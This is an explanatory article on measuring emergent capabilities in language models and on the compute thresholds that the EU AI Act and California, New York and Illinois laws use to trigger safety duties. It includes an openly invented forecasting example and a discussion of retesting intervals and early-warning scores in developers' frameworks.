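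The models here started below chance because they tended to copy an ending from the most similar example, so crossing chance worked as a criterion. On most multiple-choice tests, weak models score about 25%, which is chance, so a fitted curve starts at that level and never crosses it. The tester then has to pick a higher level, such as 30%.

Binary search is a quicker way to find a crossing among many checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues tested the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half had to contain the change, and so on, which takes about 8 tests instead of 154. This is safe only if a model never loses a skill it has gained, which they confirmed for their tasks. Yang and colleagues tracked a different measure, whether a model's answer depended more on the question or on the nearest example. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that measure changed direction three times, so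 a binary search would have been risky.

### An invented example with five sizes

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to know at what size its models can put six words in alphabetical order, and decides in advance to count a model as having the skill if it gets 10% of lists right. It has models with 125 million, 500 million, 2 billion, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of text and tuned separately. It trained the three smallest sizes three times each and the two largest once each, and the table gives averages over the runs. It sets the 32-billion-parameter model aside for the final check.

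Each model gets the same prompt and one attempt per list. The success measure is exact match. The continuous measure is the loss on the correct answer, which is the negative log-probability of the whole ordered list. A model that writes the six words in random order is right on average 1 time in 720, so guessing scores 0.14% on exact match and has a loss of ln 720, or 6.58.

| Parameters | Right out of 100 lists | Right out of 3,000 lists | Loss on the correct answer |
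|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 500 million | 0 | 3 (0.1%) | 7.2 |
| 2 billion | 1 | 36 (1.2%) | 5.1 |
| 8 billion | 7 | 210 (7.0%) | 3.6 |
| 32 billion (held out) | 22 | 660 (22.0%) | 2.5 |

Judging by exact match on 100 lists, the skill is missing in models of up to 2 billion parameters and appears at 8 billion. The single success at 2 billion could be chance, since random ordering would get at least one of 100 lists right 13% of the time. The loss, however, falls by a little under 30% at each step up to 8 billion, as if even the smallest models were steadily learning to alphabetise.

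Both conclusions are wrong. The two smallest models have losses above 6.58, so they do worse than a model that knows nothing about the alphabet but always writes the six words it was given. They may be improving only because they are learning to write those six words. On the larger test, the 500-million-parameter model got 3 lists right, where guessing would average about 4. The 2-billion-parameter model got 36, too many to be luck, and its loss is clearly below 6.58. So there is evidence of ordering from 2 billion parameters, but the test can't show whether the smaller models have any ability to order words.

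Next comes the forecast. Applying the weights for four equally spaced sizes to the logarithms of the losses gives

$$\hat{\ell}_{32} = 3.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{5.1}{10.0}} \approx 2.57.$$

To turn this into a success rate, the developer uses the two sizes that clearly beat guessing. Between them, the loss fell by 1.5 and the logarithm of the success rate rose by 1.76, or about 1.18 per unit of loss. A further fall of 1.03 in the loss should therefore multiply the 7.0% success rate by about 3.4, to roughly 24%. The rule can't hold for losses below about 1.3, where it would predict success rates above 100%.

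If the losses of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 4%, the 95% interval for the forecast loss is about 2.36 to 2.80, which corresponds to success rates of 18% to 30%. That leaves out any error in the conversion. About 86% of the variance in the forecast comes from the single run at 8 billion parameters, so a second run there would help more than any number of extra runs at the smaller sizes. The held-out model's 22% falls inside the interval. (Since the numbers are invented, this is no evidence that the method works.)

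Finally, the developer includes the held-out result and finds that accuracy reaches 10% between the two largest sizes. Interpolating on logarithmic scales puts this point at about 12 billion parameters. The 95% interval is 11 to 14 billion if it covers only uncertainty from the choice of lists, and about 9 to 17 billion if it also covers chance variation in training. The developer can report that models in this family reach 10% accuracy on six-word lists at about 12 billion parameters, with this prompt and one attempt, and that some ability to order words is measurable at 2 billion.

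### When only one closed model is available

A tester with only one model can't plot a scaling curve, and the company that runs the model may not disclose its size or show token probabilities. The tester can vary the difficulty of the task instead. For alphabetical order, that could mean lists of three, four, five and six words, with guessing rates of 1 in 6, 24, 120 and 720. Scoring only the six-word lists by exact match would miss the difference between a model that reliably orders three words but fails on six and a model that fails on both.

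Running the same items on a public family such as OLMo 2 also helps. If its scores rise with size, the test can detect the skill, so a failure by the closed model is stronger evidence that it lacks the skill. But a closed model that matches the score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model is not necessarily about that size. Testing the company's older models can show how the skill has changed between releases, but not how much of the change is due to size, because data and training method may have changed too.

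Before reporting a failure, the tester should try several prompts, allow long answers and many attempts, and fine-tune the model if the company permits it. The report should give the exact model version and the test date, because a company can change a model without changing its name. It should also give an upper limit on the success rate instead of reporting it as zero. If 300 attempts all failed, the success rate could still be almost 1%, and someone who tried 100 times at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

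## What follows for safety tests and laws that use a size threshold?

Several laws now put extra duties on developers whose models took more than a fixed amount of compute to train. This threshold only marks where close scrutiny begins, so legislators can set one without believing that dangerous skills appear at exactly that point. It still resembles the claim that smaller models aren't worth testing, and it has the same weaknesses, because the compute a skill requires differs between model families and falls over time.

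### Thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations

| Law | Training compute above | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can add models below the threshold, and providers can contest their classification |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue test |
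| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue test, plus a yearly independent audit for the larger developers |

The EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and regulators presume it has them once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

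The EU's presumption can be wrong in either direction, and its rules allow both errors to be corrected. The provider of a model above the threshold can use evidence of the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

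In the three American states, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a "frontier model". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same count. Neither definition provides a way to add a capable model that took less compute.

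Illinois's revenue test applies only to developers that already meet its size threshold. The engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. To be a frontier developer, a company must at least have started training a model above 10²⁶ operations. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9×10²⁵ operations is not a frontier developer. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model at 2×10²⁶ must publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the law as enacted uses both tests. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

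Triggers that don't depend on size are rare. One is the Commission's power to designate models. Another is in a voluntary federal scheme that a US executive order created. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the order gives no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to include.

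### The case for counting operations

The main argument for compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them before there is a model to test. A developer that plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens can multiply the two numbers together, then by six, to estimate that the run will take about 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP. As Pinsent Masons notes, the AI Act's recitals are written on the assumption that providers will know in advance that they will pass the threshold.

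Outsiders can also check the figure. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can perform 1.9×10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 53,000 A100s ten weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. The company that rents out the chips could confirm such a run without seeing the model or its training data.

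*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate a training run's compute, one from the hardware and one from the numbers of parameters and tokens. The two estimates can be compared to check what a developer declares. The study also discusses monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers as ways to find undeclared runs.

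A compute threshold also exempts small developers, because they can't afford enough compute to reach it. A university group that trains a 1-billion-parameter model doesn't have to pay for a risk assessment to prove that the law doesn't apply.

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it as a first filter to decide which developers must report and investigate, and to use capability tests to decide which safeguards are needed. They accept that capability scores and risk estimates are closer to what regulators care about, but these are harder to obtain and come later. The number of users is also unknown until after release.

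The argument about timing is strong. Compute is a fairly good proxy for capability among models trained by one recipe, but it is a poor guide to individual skills across different families. For example, GPT-3 began to do three-digit arithmetic at nearly the same compute where LaMDA scored near zero.

### What a fixed number misses

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant problems but misjudges what the thresholds are for. They write that efficiency gains weaken the link between compute and capability, but probably gradually, which gives regulators time to update the thresholds.

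The amount of time depends on how fast the compute needed for a skill falls. If it falls threefold a year, a skill that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁵ in about two years. If it falls 16-fold a year, the highest median estimate from earlier, that will take ten months. Both rates are averages over many skills, so it is reasonable to call the average decline gradual but risky to assume the same of any one dangerous skill.

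Improvements after pre-training are harder to capture in a count of operations. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, while fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the operations. If a developer pre-trained a model with 3×10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned it, New York would count about 3.03×10²⁵. But if the fine-tuning helped as much as five times the training compute, the model would perform like one trained with 1.5×10²⁶ operations.

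Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the count because it uses little computation, developers repeat it often, and scaling laws describe only pre-training. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended that regulators count all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. That seems the better rule now that some developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Neither rule solves the problem in the example, because a method that uses few operations adds little to the total, however carefully regulators count.

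Distillation creates a larger gap. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics, and pre-training its base model took about 1.7×10²³ FLOP, a sixtieth of the EU threshold. A recital of the AI Act says that developers should also count the computation used to generate synthetic data, but that would hardly change the total. Even if each of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples had been 10,000 tokens long and R1 had used all 671 billion of its parameters for every token, generating them would have taken about 10²² FLOP.

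The first version of New York's law also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition has no such clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment also replaced the tests of a developer's compute spending with the revenue test.

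Competition mathematics isn't dangerous, so the DeepSeek result doesn't show that a small model can cause a catastrophe. Some of the dangerous capabilities these laws cover may also be hard to fit into a small model. Illinois, for example, lists expert-level help with making biological or chemical weapons. That probably takes a lot of factual knowledge, which has been the hardest thing to compress, but a small model can look facts up. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation may be needed then.

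Training compute also leaves out what happens when people use the model. Erben and colleagues write that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became more accurate when its developers doubled the permitted answer length. A rule based on training compute can't account for the answer length a user later chooses.

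*Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that rules based on training compute may lock in particular technologies and business models and fail to capture the true level of risk. Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in the outcome, were among those that gave the work support or input. The objection about risk is still sound, and Heim and Koessler concede most of it.

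### Open-weight models a few months behind

In July 2026, the UK's AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. That lag indicates how long a worrying skill takes to spread, because the developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters and anyone can download the model, run it privately and fine-tune it.

A closed model's developer can limit who uses it and block suspicious requests. If AISI's estimate holds for a skill, those limits delay wider access to it by about half a year. The estimate covers only two models and one field, so the delay could be quite different for biology or persuasion.

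A lag in months doesn't show how much compute the followers used. They may have trained on nearly as much as the leaders, or learned from the leaders' output. Efficiency gains of 3 to 16 times a year would, on their own, cut the compute needed to match a given model by a factor of 1.9 to 5 in seven months. A developer could then match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by using between 2×10²⁵ and 5.3×10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold in all three American states but above the EU's.

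### Should the threshold go up or down?

Most political pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and letting providers rebut the classification. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

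The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, but Article 51 doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Under the article, the Commission must take account of better algorithms, which would justify a lower threshold because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. The thresholds should also reflect the state of the art under the same article, which would justify a higher one as the leading models grow.

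These aims lead to very different thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that continued, a threshold that began at 10²⁵ and kept pace with the largest models would reach 1.6×10²⁶ after two years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a threshold that tracked a fixed level of capability would fall to 1.1×10²⁴ over the same two years, lower than the first by a factor of 144.

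Erben and colleagues recommend setting the threshold so that it catches the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it regularly, because tracking a fixed level of capability becomes increasingly difficult. Their study advises the Commission but doesn't represent its position. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so by the study's standard it will soon be too low as well.

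A threshold that rises with the leading models keeps regulators' workload manageable, and makes sense if the main worry is skills nobody has seen before. It works badly for skills already known to be dangerous. The 25th-best model of 2028 may be better at cyberattacks than the best model of 2026, yet it would escape scrutiny because other models had improved even more.

Heim and Koessler list other reasons to change the threshold. Regulators could raise it if the models they examine turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings too many small developers into scope. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks. They suggest combining compute with capability tests or, after release, with the number of users.

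A regulator could also check the threshold by testing some models below it. If those models fail a well-designed set of dangerous tasks even after fine-tuning, the threshold is probably low enough for now. If one succeeds, the Commission has a reason to designate it, but the American definitions would exclude it until someone amended them.

### Deciding when to test again

A model crosses a legal threshold once, but its skills keep changing. New York and Illinois leave much of the timing of updates and new disclosures to developers. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes what will trigger an update to the framework and how the company decides whether a modified model needs new disclosures. It must review the framework at least once a year. If AISI's estimate is typical, a skill could reach open-weight models well before the next yearly review.

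Early company frameworks gave more specific intervals, often in effective compute, which adjusts actual compute for better methods:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times g,$$

where g is how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. A developer that doubles its compute and uses a recipe three times as efficient has increased its effective compute sixfold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's first framework, from the same year, after every twofold one. Google DeepMind's of 2024 aimed for every sixfold increase. All three companies have since revised those documents, so the figures are history.

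Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute is harder to measure than compute. In addition, g has no single value. A short extra stage of training improved PaLM's performance on most of the tasks its developers tested but worsened it on some others. A developer who estimates g from average loss could therefore test too late for a skill that has improved faster than the average.

Time is a useful second trigger for testing, because a model can become more capable without new pre-training as people find better prompts, fine-tuning methods and tools for it. Anthropic's 2023 policy also required tests every three months for this reason, and Google DeepMind's first framework had a similar interval for progress in fine-tuning.

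Whatever the interval, a developer needs warning if a model might reach the level of concern before the next test. It can set an early-warning score below that level, with the gap depending on the size of the step. Suppose the level of concern is success on 50% of a set of tasks, and success rates follow the Apple group's formula, with −log Q halving for every tenfold increase in effective compute.

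| Increase in effective compute before the next test | Score now that would grow to 50% by then |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 43% |
| 4 times | 35% |
| 6 times | 30% |
| 20 times | 18% |

The warning score should be a little lower still, to allow for chance. On a test with 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 35% has about a 5% chance of scoring 27% or less, so a developer who tests after every fourfold increase might set the warning score at 27%.

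This works only if the score rises before the model reaches the level of concern. For a long task, the number of steps completed, as in AISI's simulated network attack, is therefore a better measure than complete success. Forecasts from fine-tuned models could also help, but those made so far reached only about two to four times the compute, which would not have covered a sixfold interval.

The last row of the table is most relevant to open-weight models. After publishing the parameters, a developer can't withdraw the model if a later test goes badly, and other people will keep improving it. If their improvements can be worth up to 20 times the compute, the upper end of the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, a model that now succeeds on 18% of the tasks could reach the 50% level after release. The developer would have to respond to that possibility before publishing.
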